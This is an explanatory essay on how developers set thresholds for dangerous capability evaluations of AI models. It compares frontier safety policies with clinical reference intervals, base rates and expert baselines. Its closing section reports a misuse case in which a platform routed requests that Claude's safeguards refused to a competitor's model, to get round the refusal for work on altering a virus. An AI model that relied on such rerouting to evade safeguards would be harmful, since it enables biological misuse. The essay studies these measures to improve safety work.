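# Setting decision thresholds for dangerous capability evaluations without established baselines

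## From a test score to a safety decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers mostly test for help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to automate AI research. Some evaluations are automated, so the model works through questions or tasks and a program marks the results. Others take people and time. For example, experts may try to get dangerous help from a model, or volunteers may attempt laboratory work with its assistance.

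A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, meaning abilities at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Regulators now expect something similar. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk. Both let developers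 decide where to set those thresholds or tiers.

That decision is hard because there is little record of which models cause disasters. If developers had test scores for thousands of models and knew which ones had caused disasters, they could look up the score at which disasters start to occur. Laboratory medicine has longer experience with setting cutoffs for test results, and some of its terms apply here.

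### The links between score and safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step from test to safeguard. The company starts with the harm it wants to prevent, an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its staff then write a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to such harm, and derive capability thresholds from it. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known biological or chemical threats. The higher "Critical" threshold includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

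An ability described in words can't be measured directly, so OpenAI builds automated tests whose tasks stand in for the ability. It sets in advance a level of performance that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. This level is an indicator cutoff, which OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which can draw on expert assessments as well as scores.

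When a new model is ready for testing, the company works through the links in the other direction:

1. Testers obtain a score.
2. They compare the score with the indicator cutoff.
3. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has reached the capability threshold, or asks for deeper study first.
4. The threat model connects that capability to a risk of severe harm.
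5. The policy requires safeguards against that risk: before release for a High model, and already during development for a Critical one.

Only the score is a measurement in the ordinary sense, and even it depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, and still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model. The indicator cutoff is a number somebody chose. The company decides whether the model has reached the capability threshold through what it calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The step from capability to risk is an argument about what attackers would try and where they would fail. For safeguards, testers can count how often a filter lets a dangerous request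 through, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough.

Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic goes further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), writing that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, whatever form the evidence takes. It does include a number in its threshold for automated research, which Anthropic will consider met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate.

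The indicator cutoff and the capability threshold can differ. Google sets its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment, and calls the gap a safety buffer. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the dangerous level and that the risk is acceptable, the company may update the threshold. This is sensible when the test was too easy, but it also means that Google's judgement of how close a model is to the dangerous level can change the threshold that was meant to indicate this.

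OpenAI went through the whole sequence in public in August and September 2026, with a model named Astra. The company first announced that, after preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It did not wait for a final answer. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it slowed development and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. On September 1, after more testing, the company concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. (The policy itself was in motion by then: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite in August.)

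Astra also had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on known vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. The Critical threshold, however, concerns previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A perfect score on known flaws is good reason to suspect that a model can find and exploit new ones, but this is still an inference. A perfect score also doesn't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test, because the test has no harder questions.

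### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm, usually as a likelihood together with a severity. A hypothetical example is a limit of a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. Aviation regulators set this kind of threshold as an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail.

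*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains why the AI field has mostly not done the same. Historical data are lacking, AI systems may fail in unprecedented ways, and the interaction between a model and society is hard to quantify. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than the amount of computation used in training.

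The compromise has a drawback that the Forum also acknowledges, which is that a capability threshold can miss the context of use. Two equally capable models carry different risks if one runs inside a company under close monitoring and anyone can download the other. A second drawback is less visible. When a developer writes that a model able to help novices make known biological weapons needs safeguards, it has implicitly decided that the risk without them is unacceptable, but it has not said how large it believes that risk to be. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether its biological and cyber thresholds tolerate similar amounts of harm. Leonie Koessler and colleagues have proposed using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which would make that estimate explicit.

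### Usual results and harmful results

A patient who asks whether a blood test result is normal may want to know how it compares with other people's, or whether it is a reason to worry. *Are my Laboratory Results Normal?* (Ceriotti and Henny, 2008) shows that the two answers can differ, using the example of fasting glucose, the sugar in the blood after a night without food.

A reference interval is the range of results, usually the central 95%, in a defined reference population. In health care, that population is typically a sample of people without the relevant diseases. For fasting glucose in adults, Ceriotti and Henny give an interval of 70 to 115 milligrams per decilitre. A decision limit is a test value tied to an outcome or an action, regardless of how common that value is in the population. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 126 or above and regard results from 100 to 125 as impaired fasting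 glucose, a grey zone short of diabetes. A result of 110 is therefore within the reference interval but also in the range for impaired fasting glucose.

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is the reverse case. The reference interval for men is 14.0 to 17.5 grams per decilitre, but the decision limit for anaemia is 13.0. A man with 13.5 has an unusual result but does not have anaemia. Such cases are expected because the interval covers only 95% of unaffected people. Doctors consider a blood transfusion at a much lower decision limit, around 7.0. One quantity can have several decision limits, each for a different action, much as OpenAI attaches different duties to High and Critical.

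Applied to AI, this distinction means that a developer can't tell whether a new model is dangerous just by comparing its score with those of other recent models, though that comparison is easy to make. If those models could all help a novice make a weapon, a new model with a typical score would be dangerous too. An unusually high score is also little evidence of danger if lack of the tested skill is not what holds attackers back.

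### False alarms and misses

Any cutoff testers choose will misclassify some models. Suppose they run one evaluation on 1,000 models, and we know which ones have the dangerous ability. All the counts in this example are invented.

| | Has the ability | Lacks the ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the cutoff | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Score below the cutoff | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

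The 49 harmless models above the cutoff are false alarms, and the 2 dangerous models below it are misses. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are correct, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity look good. Because the base rate is low, harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones, and even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the dangerous models do. If 200 of the 1,000 models had the ability, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of alarms would be correct. OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for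 sensitivity, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A developer cannot promise high precision based on the quality of the test alone, because precision also depends on how common dangerous models are.

Moving the cutoff trades one kind of error for the other. A lower cutoff might catch 19 of the 20 dangerous models but raise the number of false alarms from 49 to 147. Whether one more catch is worth 98 more false alarms depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm delays a product and wastes safeguards, while a miss puts a dangerous model in public hands. The clinical chemist F. William Sunderman made the same point about blood tests in 1975. According to Ceriotti and Henny, he required a decision limit to take into account the test's sensitivity and specificity, how common the disease is, and the consequences of wrong diagnoses in both directions. In 2008, they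 could point to only a few limits that met his criteria. Doctors, too, often use limits set without the full calculation, though they can usually use patients' later health to correct a bad one.

### What is missing without an established baseline

AI developers lack most of what they would need to fill in such a table with real data. They have no agreed reference population, for example. Glucose tests use adults free of certain diseases, but AI evaluations could use every released model, the leading models of the past year or one company's own earlier models. Each choice would make a different score look ordinary.

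The table's column headings are also a problem, because identifying which models truly have a dangerous ability, or which would lead to disaster, requires data on outcomes. AI-enabled catastrophes on the scale these policies address are few or absent, which leaves the cutoffs unchecked. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

The tests also change as models improve. When the newest model gets full marks on a benchmark, that benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger successor, so testers write a harder one, and scores from different years stop being comparable. Clinical laboratories change their methods too, but they can run the old and new methods on the same blood, and both measure the same substance.

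AI models also improve between tests, sometimes without new training. A model may gain practical ability months after its evaluation because somebody has written better scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. Ceriotti and Henny argue that a well-made reference interval could and should stay stable because it reflects the biology of a population, but AI models have no comparable source of stability.

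"Baseline" also has a narrower meaning, which is easy to confuse with the base rate. A comparison baseline is the condition against which testers measure a model's effect, whereas a base rate is how often something happens. Developers have chosen different comparison baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, but measures its effect on AI research against its own researchers in 2024. Google uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons.

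A model's uplift, the improvement in people's performance that comes from access to it, depends on the baseline. Suppose 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory project with the tools of 2021, 25% with the best models of 2023 and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the tools of 2021 but only 5 over the models of 2023. A trial with volunteers can estimate this uplift but not the base rate, which is how many people with bad intentions will attempt such a project. With an uplift of 20 points, ten attempts a year would mean two more successes a year, and a hundred attempts would mean twenty.

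Google keeps these inputs separate. Its capability thresholds refer to a world without generative AI. It considers the past frequency of related events later, when judging whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. At that stage, Google may also consider what other public models can do. It reasons that releasing another model adds little risk if those models are as capable and have few protections. OpenAI likewise keeps 2021 as the baseline for its biological threshold, but it may adjust the required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its own safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's. So a model can cross a threshold measured against a fixed point in the past, while the safeguards that follow depend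 partly on what competitors are doing now.

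## Evidence from score distributions

The easiest way to judge a test result is to compare it with other results on the same test. Clinical laboratories have a formal procedure for this. AI developers do it more loosely whenever they report that a model beat human experts or an earlier model.

### How laboratories build a reference interval

The standard procedure comes from a 2008 guideline by two bodies, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) and the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC). Ozarda, in *Reference intervals*, and Henny, Vassault and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendation for the review of biological reference intervals in medical laboratories*, describe the steps. A laboratory that wants an interval for some substance in the blood does the following:

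1. It defines the population that the interval should describe, such as healthy adults, and lists what else can change the result, such as meals, exercise or the time of day.
2. It excludes unhealthy people, mostly by questionnaire. Common grounds for exclusion are illness, long-term medication, excess weight, smoking and drinking.
3. It takes samples from at least 120 of the remaining people and handles them just like patients' samples.
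4. It removes outliers. By one common rule, staff discard the most extreme result if the gap to its neighbour is more than a third of the whole range.
5. It ranks the results and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.
6. It calculates a 90% confidence interval for each limit.
7. If groups such as men and women differ enough, it makes a separate interval for each.

The percentiles come from the ranked results. *Reference range* derives a formula for the lower limit of an interval that should hold a share P of the population. In a sample of n people, the limit's rank is (n + 1)(1 − P)/2, rounded down to a whole number. With 120 people and P = 0.95, the expression equals 121 × 0.025 = 3.025, which rounds down to 3, so the lower limit is the third-lowest result and the upper limit is the third-highest. A new person from the same population then has a 95% chance of falling between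 the two.

*Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* points out that a laboratory could calculate limits from as few as 39 people, but the limits would be the lowest and highest results. One sick person in the sample could then set the limit. The figure of 120 comes from the confidence intervals. The chance that none of 120 people falls below the population's true 2.5th percentile is 0.975 to the power of 120, or just under 5%. The lowest result can therefore serve as the bottom of a 90% confidence interval, and the seventh-lowest as its top. In the same way, the true upper limit probably lies between the 114th result and the 120th. If those seven results are far apart, the limit is imprecise, even though the laboratory prints a single number. Henny and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that each confidence interval should be narrower than a fifth of the reference interval.

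Splitting by group requires 120 people in each group, but it matters because the same result can mean different things in different groups. Ceriotti and Henny give the example of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. A level of 0.8 milligrams per decilitre is normal in a man but suggests impaired kidneys in a five-year-old boy.

Few laboratories can do all this, so the guideline lets them take an interval from a manufacturer or another laboratory and check it on 20 local healthy people. If no more than two fall outside, the laboratory may adopt the interval. This check is lenient. If 10% of local healthy people fell outside the interval, twice as many as should, it would still pass about two times in three.

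Laboratories can also save effort by using results they already have. *Indirect methods for reference interval determination* (Jones, Haeckel and colleagues, 2018) reviews, for an IFCC committee, methods that extract an interval from the results of routine patient care. These indirect methods assume that most of the stored results come from people without the disease in question, and that these people's results form a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. Sick people mostly add results at the edges, so the analyst fits a curve to the central part alone and reads the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles off it. In the Bhattacharya method, which dates from before computers, the analyst sorts the results into bins of equal width and takes the logarithm of the ratio between each bin's count and the next. For a bell curve these logarithms lie on a straight line, so a straight run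 of four to six bins points to the healthy group, and the line gives its mean and spread.

Indirect methods are fast and cheap, and can draw on more than 10,000 people. Jones and colleagues recommend precautions such as preferring outpatients and using only one result per patient, because doctors retest sick people more often. The main danger is a common disease that shifts results only slightly, because the centre of the distribution then no longer represents healthy people. Experts disagree on how far to trust these methods. The IFCC committee encourages them, while Henny and colleagues note that the CLSI and IFCC guideline does not recommend mining a laboratory's own data.

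With either approach, about 5% of healthy people fall outside the interval, because the laboratory sets the limits to cut off 2.5% at each end. A healthy person who takes twenty unrelated tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside its interval. Ceriotti and Henny write that the warning flags on laboratory reports usually terrify patients who do not know this. The calculation would also work if all 120 people in the sample were ill, and 95% of similarly ill people would then count as normal. None of the seven steps measures harm, and only the second, choosing whom to exclude, takes health into account.

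### Liver tests and undetected disease

The enzyme alanine aminotransferase (ALT) leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells, so doctors treat a high level as a sign of liver disease. According to *Normal Limit for Serum Alanine Aminotransferase Level and Distribution of Metabolic Factors*, the upper limit of normal had been 40 units per litre since the 1950s. Such limits came from testing people who seemed healthy, but many of them probably had fatty liver, which often causes no symptoms. Their results raised the limit, which made other people with the same condition look normal.

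In 2002 Prati and colleagues tried to correct this by leaving out people at risk of liver disease, and arrived at much lower limits of 30 for men and 19 for women. Åberg, Jula and colleagues (2025) explain in *Updated Reference Limits for Liver Blood Tests* that part of the drop had other causes. Prati's group used an older version of the test and took the 95th percentile instead of the usual 97.5th. They also excluded all men with results above 40 and all women with results above 30 beforehand, which guaranteed that the new limits could not exceed the old one. Prati and others later repeated the exercise with the standardised test on 21,296 blood donors. That study, *Definition of Healthy Ranges for Alanine Aminotransferase Levels* (Valenti, Pelusi and colleagues, 2021), put the limits at 42 for men and 30 for women.

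Åberg and colleagues studied the effect of exclusions directly by recalculating the limits for a representative sample of Finnish adults as they removed more people. They could exclude people based on a blood test for liver scarring, an index of fatty liver, or a record of liver disease in the national registers over the next ten years.

| People included | Number | Upper ALT limit, men | Upper ALT limit, women |
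|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 5,412 | 84 | 50 |
| No sign of liver disease | 1,682 | 57 | 39 |
| Also no risk factors, such as excess weight or heavy drinking | 637 | 58 | 36 |
| Also no relevant medicines or other illnesses | 396 | 57 | 35 |

The first exclusion lowered the men's limit by 27 units but the median only from 27 to 22. Undetected disease mainly affects the top of the distribution, which determines the upper limit. The strictest group included only 7% of the sample, so people who are "healthy" by this standard are far from typical.

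Even after such careful selection, the upper limit depends on choices unrelated to the liver. The strictest group included 137 men with an ALT result, barely above the minimum of 120. Ranking their results gives an upper limit of 57. The limit would be 47 if the researchers first took logarithms to make the distribution more symmetrical, and 41 if they used the 95th percentile. Laboratories differ at least as much in practice. In a survey summarised by NEJM Clinician, 67 Indiana laboratories reported upper limits from 31 to 72, and 39% of them relied on the manufacturer's recommendation alone.

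Åberg and colleagues then compared the limits with later illness, which the standard procedure does not do. They followed 20,423 other Finns, of whom 104 developed cirrhosis, liver cancer or another serious liver condition. Among people within the ALT limits, 0.3% did so within ten years. Among those above three times the upper limit, the figure was higher but still small, at 3.8%, and it rests on only 53 people. About two thirds of the serious cases occurred in people whose ALT had been within the limits, because that group was so large.

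Results at the same multiple of the upper limit also carried different risks on different tests. At two to three times the limit, the ten-year risk was 3.2% for ALT but 12.6% for a related enzyme, AST, even though both limits came from the same healthy people by the same method.

Lower limits also raise more false alarms. Sadovsky, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reported an objection from an editorial on Prati's study: the lower range would send many more people for further tests, and the extra hepatitis C patients it found would mostly have mild disease that treatment had not been shown to improve. Doctors can also keep the reference interval and act at a different number. *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)* describes a service that starts further investigation at an ALT of 30, although the local upper reference limit is 55. This decision limit of 30 has to be justified by what the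 investigations find. For some tests, such as HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, decision limits have replaced reference intervals. *Mild Hypertransaminasemia in Primary Care* gives two conditions for setting limits by health outcomes: laboratories must get comparable results, and the level must be precisely related to the harm.

### Human experts as the reference group

AI evaluators often use human experts as their reference group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives two reasons: people often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence, and human scores are a steadier comparison than the latest models' scores.

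A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, built to measure whether a model can help when laboratory work goes wrong. Each of the 322 questions describes an experiment, usually with an image, and asks what happened or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that it recruited virologists by email and at a conference. The virologists needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had nearly six years on average. The post says 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions, whereas AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts the number of virologists at 57. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search.

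The human baseline was 22.1%, the average score of virologists on questions that SecureBio had matched to their declared specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on their own sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

Models have since moved further ahead of experts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the 2026 OpenAI model scored about 54%, more than twice the experts' average. Most other published multiple-choice tests of biological risk have little room left to measure progress. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows models scoring mostly below the expert baselines in early 2023, then passing them and rapidly approaching full marks.

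An average of 22.1% seems low for people answering questions in their own field. This is partly because SecureBio looked for hard questions, and partly because the correct answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists, which individuals matched less often than SecureBio had expected. Easier questions would have raised the experts' average, and might have made a model's lead smaller or larger. A model that scores twice as high as the experts on these 322 questions therefore doesn't necessarily have twice their ability.

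The number of experts matters too. McCaslin and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Wei and others, warn that small samples make human baselines noisy, a frequent problem in machine learning. SecureBio does not say in its post how many virologists took the test. Estimating a percentile near the edge of a distribution takes more people than estimating an average, and "better than 94% of virologists" is such a percentile. If 35 people had taken the test, that claim would depend on the two who beat the model. The STREAM standard includes an invented example of good reporting in which 15 experts average 62% (95% confidence interval 52% to 72%), but 15 people would be far too few for a reference interval.

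McCaslin and colleagues also object to reports that use the word "expert" without explaining it, because the expertise may have little to do with the threat. Recruitment can bias the sample, for example if all the experts come from one research group. Evaluators sometimes shorten the test for humans to save money, so people and models no longer take the same test. Clinical laboratories have rules for most of these matters, including how staff store specimens.

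AI researchers often don't report such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 have a human baseline, and only one of those states how much time people had. Reports on dangerous capabilities also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM standard and found them weak on sample questions and on how testers had elicited the models' abilities.

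Whether AI agents outscore human experts can depend on the time limit. *K-Bench* (2026) cites a result from RE-Bench, a 2024 set of research engineering tasks, in which agents outscored experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight. Today's agents are much stronger, but any comparison still needs a time limit, and nobody has established which limit matches the threat from an attacker, who may have months.

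Evaluators must also choose which human score to use. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models design experiments, recruited 24 researchers, had at least two attempt each task and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. This standard is demanding, but it rises as more people attempt each task, even if they are no more skilled. *ALE-Bench* (2025), based on programming contests, placed OpenAI's o4-mini-high in the top 11.8% of humans by contest rating but only in the top 22.3% by average performance. Like the choice between the 95th and 97.5th percentiles for ALT, these choices can move a cutoff a long way without any new information about danger.

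### Whether beating experts means danger

SecureBio writes that its test "does not measure hazardousness per se", since it covers standard methods that virologists use every day for beneficial research. It argues that the results still matter because laboratory work often fails on problems that textbooks don't cover, which researchers normally solve by asking experienced colleagues. A model that can replace those colleagues removes an obstacle for both well-meaning students and attackers.

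This is a reasonable argument for concern, but it leaves out several steps. A novice has to reach the point where such a problem comes up, notice it, describe it well enough to get good advice, and carry out the advice by hand. SecureBio acknowledges part of this objection and replies that tutorials, manuals and the same models can bring a novice to that point. Trials that give only some volunteers access to a model could test whether they do.

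The experts' average could also be too high as a danger threshold. Virologists who would score around 22% on this test still work as virologists. A novice with almost no knowledge might gain a lot from a model that scores 15%, particularly since the novice can ask again when the first suggestion fails. There is no reason a model should become dangerous exactly at the average score of specialists on hard questions. Evaluators use that average because it is available and easy to understand.

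Models surpassed the median virologist in early 2024, and no catastrophe of the kind that safety policies address is known to have followed. This is weak evidence that crossing that line is not enough to cause one quickly. But developers have added safeguards in the meantime, and few people may have tried to build biological weapons, so the absence of a disaster does not prove that the ability is harmless.

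A score well below the experts' can be reassuring, but only if a model with the dangerous ability would be unlikely to score that low. A normal liver test can be falsely reassuring because people with serious disease often have one too. Åberg and colleagues cite findings that 72% to 88% of people with advanced liver scarring in primary care had a normal ALT.

### Earlier models as the reference population

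Comparing a new model with its predecessors costs less than hiring virologists, because testers already have the scores. A developer could collect the results of all released models, calculate the 97.5th percentile and examine any model that scores above it. Laboratories would call this an indirect method, because it uses results produced for other purposes.

The calculation assumes, however, that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones. If the new model were interchangeable with 39 older ones, it would have a 1 in 40 chance of outscoring them all. But AI models improve, so a new leading model usually beats its predecessors. On the virology test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, o3 43.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%. An interval based on older models would flag nearly every new leading model, whether or not it was dangerous. The developer could avoid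 this by adding each new model to the reference population, but then the limit would rise with the models' abilities. This is threshold drift, the movement of a threshold toward current practice without new evidence about harm. Undetected fatty liver raised the limit for ALT in the same way.

A sample of 120 models also provides less information than a sample of 120 unrelated people, because a few companies make most of the leading models and successive versions share much of their training data and methods. Including several snapshots of one model would distort the sample in the same way as including repeat tests of one sick patient.

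Refusals also make models' scores hard to compare. In tests of an unreleased model, SecureBio found that two earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes these models look less able than they are, but excluding refusals means comparing models on different questions. Developers now remove refusals from new models to measure their full ability, and models that still refuse are a poor reference population for such models.

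Ceriotti and Henny note that a patient's result can be within the reference interval and still be far from that patient's usual level, so doctors also look at changes over time. A developer can likewise compare a model with its direct predecessor, and a large jump is a good reason to test more thoroughly. But Ozarda explains that a personal baseline requires results from a time when the patient was in a steady state. A series of AI models has no such state, so comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a dangerous ability that builds up through many small improvements.

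The hardest question is which models to count as healthy. Ideally, the reference population would include only models known to lack the dangerous ability, but a developer who could identify them would hardly need the interval. Åberg and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding people on evidence other than ALT, including ten years of hospital records. For AI models, such evidence could come from trials in which a model gave novices little help, or from years of public use without known misuse. Public use is most informative for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. A clean record for a model that runs only on its developer's servers may be due to the filters around it.

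Even this evidence could miss a problem that is present but that nobody has looked for properly, as happened with fatty liver and ALT. It would also favour old and weak models, since only they have been public for years. Developers would have to avoid excluding models for scoring high on the test in question, since that would repeat Prati's mistake and determine the result in advance.

An interval from such a population could still help developers decide which models to examine more closely. A new model that scores no higher than models with a long clean record gives little new cause for alarm, provided that the test is sensitive and the testers elicited the model's abilities properly. A model that scores higher is outside the range of experience, so the developer needs other evidence to judge whether it is dangerous. It is doubtful that there are enough suitable models. The Finnish researchers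 began with 5,412 people and ended with 396, and a similarly strict selection among AI models might not leave even the 39 that the simplest calculation requires.

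## Evidence from observed harm

To learn whether a model's abilities lead to harm, somebody has to observe the harm and relate it to test results. Comparing the model with experts or earlier models can't show this. For example, doctors first diagnosed diabetes from unusually high blood sugar, and later moved to limits based on damage to patients' eyes.

### How doctors set the diabetes limit

Doctors diagnose diabetes when a person's HbA1c, the share of their haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it, is 6.5% or above. Red blood cells last about three months, so HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over that time. The 6.5% threshold comes from studies of retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye caused by years of high blood sugar. Doctors can often see this damage in photographs before the patient notices anything.

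According to *Hemoglobin A1c measurement for the diagnosis of Type 2 diabetes in children*, the earliest criteria for diabetes were based on deviation from normal values, as a reference interval is. In 1997 an expert committee examined population data and found that retinopathy became steadily more common above certain glucose levels, and those levels became the basis for diagnosis. The limit for fasting glucose fell that year from 140 milligrams per decilitre to the present 126, according to *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy*. HbA1c was adopted for diagnosis later, partly because laboratories first had to standardize its measurement. An International Expert Committee recommended the 6.5% limit in 2009.

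The committee drew on DETECT-2, a project that pooled surveys from several countries. Colagiuri and colleagues published the full analysis in 2011, covering 44,623 people from nine studies, about 28,000 of whom had an HbA1c result. They counted only moderate or worse retinopathy, since mild damage also occurs in people without diabetes. They sorted people by HbA1c into twenty groups of equal size and compared the share with retinopathy in each. Few people with an HbA1c below 6.0% had retinopathy, and the share rose at higher HbA1c levels. The researchers placed the threshold between 6.3% and 6.7%.

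Smaller studies have put the rise at somewhat different levels. *Thresholds of various glycemic measures for diagnosing diabetes* surveyed 2,681 Japanese adults and found that retinopathy became much more common around the ninth of ten groups, where HbA1c ranged from 5.9% to 6.2%. A French study put the rise at 6.0%. *Evaluation for Fasting and 2-hour Glucose and HbA1c for Diagnosing Diabetes* (Xin, Yuan and colleagues, 2012), a study in Beijing, also found the increase in the ninth group. Only 52 people in the Japanese survey had retinopathy, about five per group on average, so a few more or fewer cases could have moved the apparent start of the rise.

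Researchers can also calculate sensitivity and specificity for every possible cutoff and, by one common rule, choose the cutoff with the largest sum. DETECT-2 obtained 6.4% this way. The rule implies a judgement about how many extra false alarms are acceptable to catch one more case. The Japanese survey had 52 people with retinopathy and 2,629 without it. Catching one more case raises sensitivity by 1/52, and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/2,629, so the rule allows up to 50 extra false alarms per extra case caught. With twice as many cases in a sample of the same size, it would allow only about 24, even if each miss and each false alarm did as much harm as before.

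Risk may also rise without a natural break. *Diagnosing type 2 diabetes using Hemoglobin A1c* describes blood glucose as a continuum from normal to diabetic, and Wong and colleagues compared three populations in 2008 and found no clear and consistent glucose threshold for retinopathy. A smooth curve can look as if it has a threshold. Suppose the risk of retinopathy is 0.1% at an HbA1c of 5.0% and doubles with every half point. It is then 0.4% at 6.0%, 1.6% at 7.0% and 6.4% at 8.0%. On an ordinary chart the curve seems to start rising sharply around 7%, but on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line.

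A limit also misses some harm even if the threshold is real. *The Association of Retinopathy and Plasma Glucose and HbA1c* confirmed a threshold effect in a Chinese population, but 15% of the participants with retinopathy had normal glucose. The 2009 committee warned against treating 6.5% as an absolute dividing line, and *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* lists HbA1c among the tests whose decision limits experts set by consensus. The studies make a limit of 5% or 8% look unreasonable, but people had to choose a value within the range from about 6% to 6.7%.

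### Three routes to a decision limit

Ceriotti and Henny distinguish three ways to set a decision limit. The first is Bayesian and combines the test's sensitivity and specificity with the frequency of the disease and the consequences of each kind of error, as Sunderman wanted. The second is epidemiological and is based on the test results at which harm becomes more common in a population, as in the retinopathy studies. The third is clinical experience, or what doctors have seen happen to their patients.

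Clinical experience can be studied systematically. *Extracting Physician Group Intelligence from Electronic Health Records* points out that the test result that changes a doctor's decision depends more on the available actions and the doctor's knowledge, experience and intuition than on the percentiles of healthy people. To measure this, the researchers looked at how the first result of each of 97 laboratory tests affected how soon doctors repeated the test. A quick repeat suggests that the doctor found the result worrying. Researchers could study AI developers in the same way, by recording which scores lead safety staff to order deeper testing.

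Such a study would reproduce any mistake that the staff share. Doctors see many of their patients again and learn how they fared, but AI testers rarely learn what users did with a model, so they know much more about tests than about consequences. The Bayesian route has the same problem, because nobody can estimate a test's sensitivity to danger without knowing which models were dangerous. All three routes therefore need some record of outcomes.

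### Misuse reports in biology

For biological weapons, developers have some reports of suspicious use but no series of outcomes to plot against evaluation scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases from the company's own platform. Anthropic writes that, to its knowledge, no company had publicly shared such evidence before.

In one case, a classifier that filters out dangerous requests blocked a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developer had set it up so that when Claude refused a request, the request went to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

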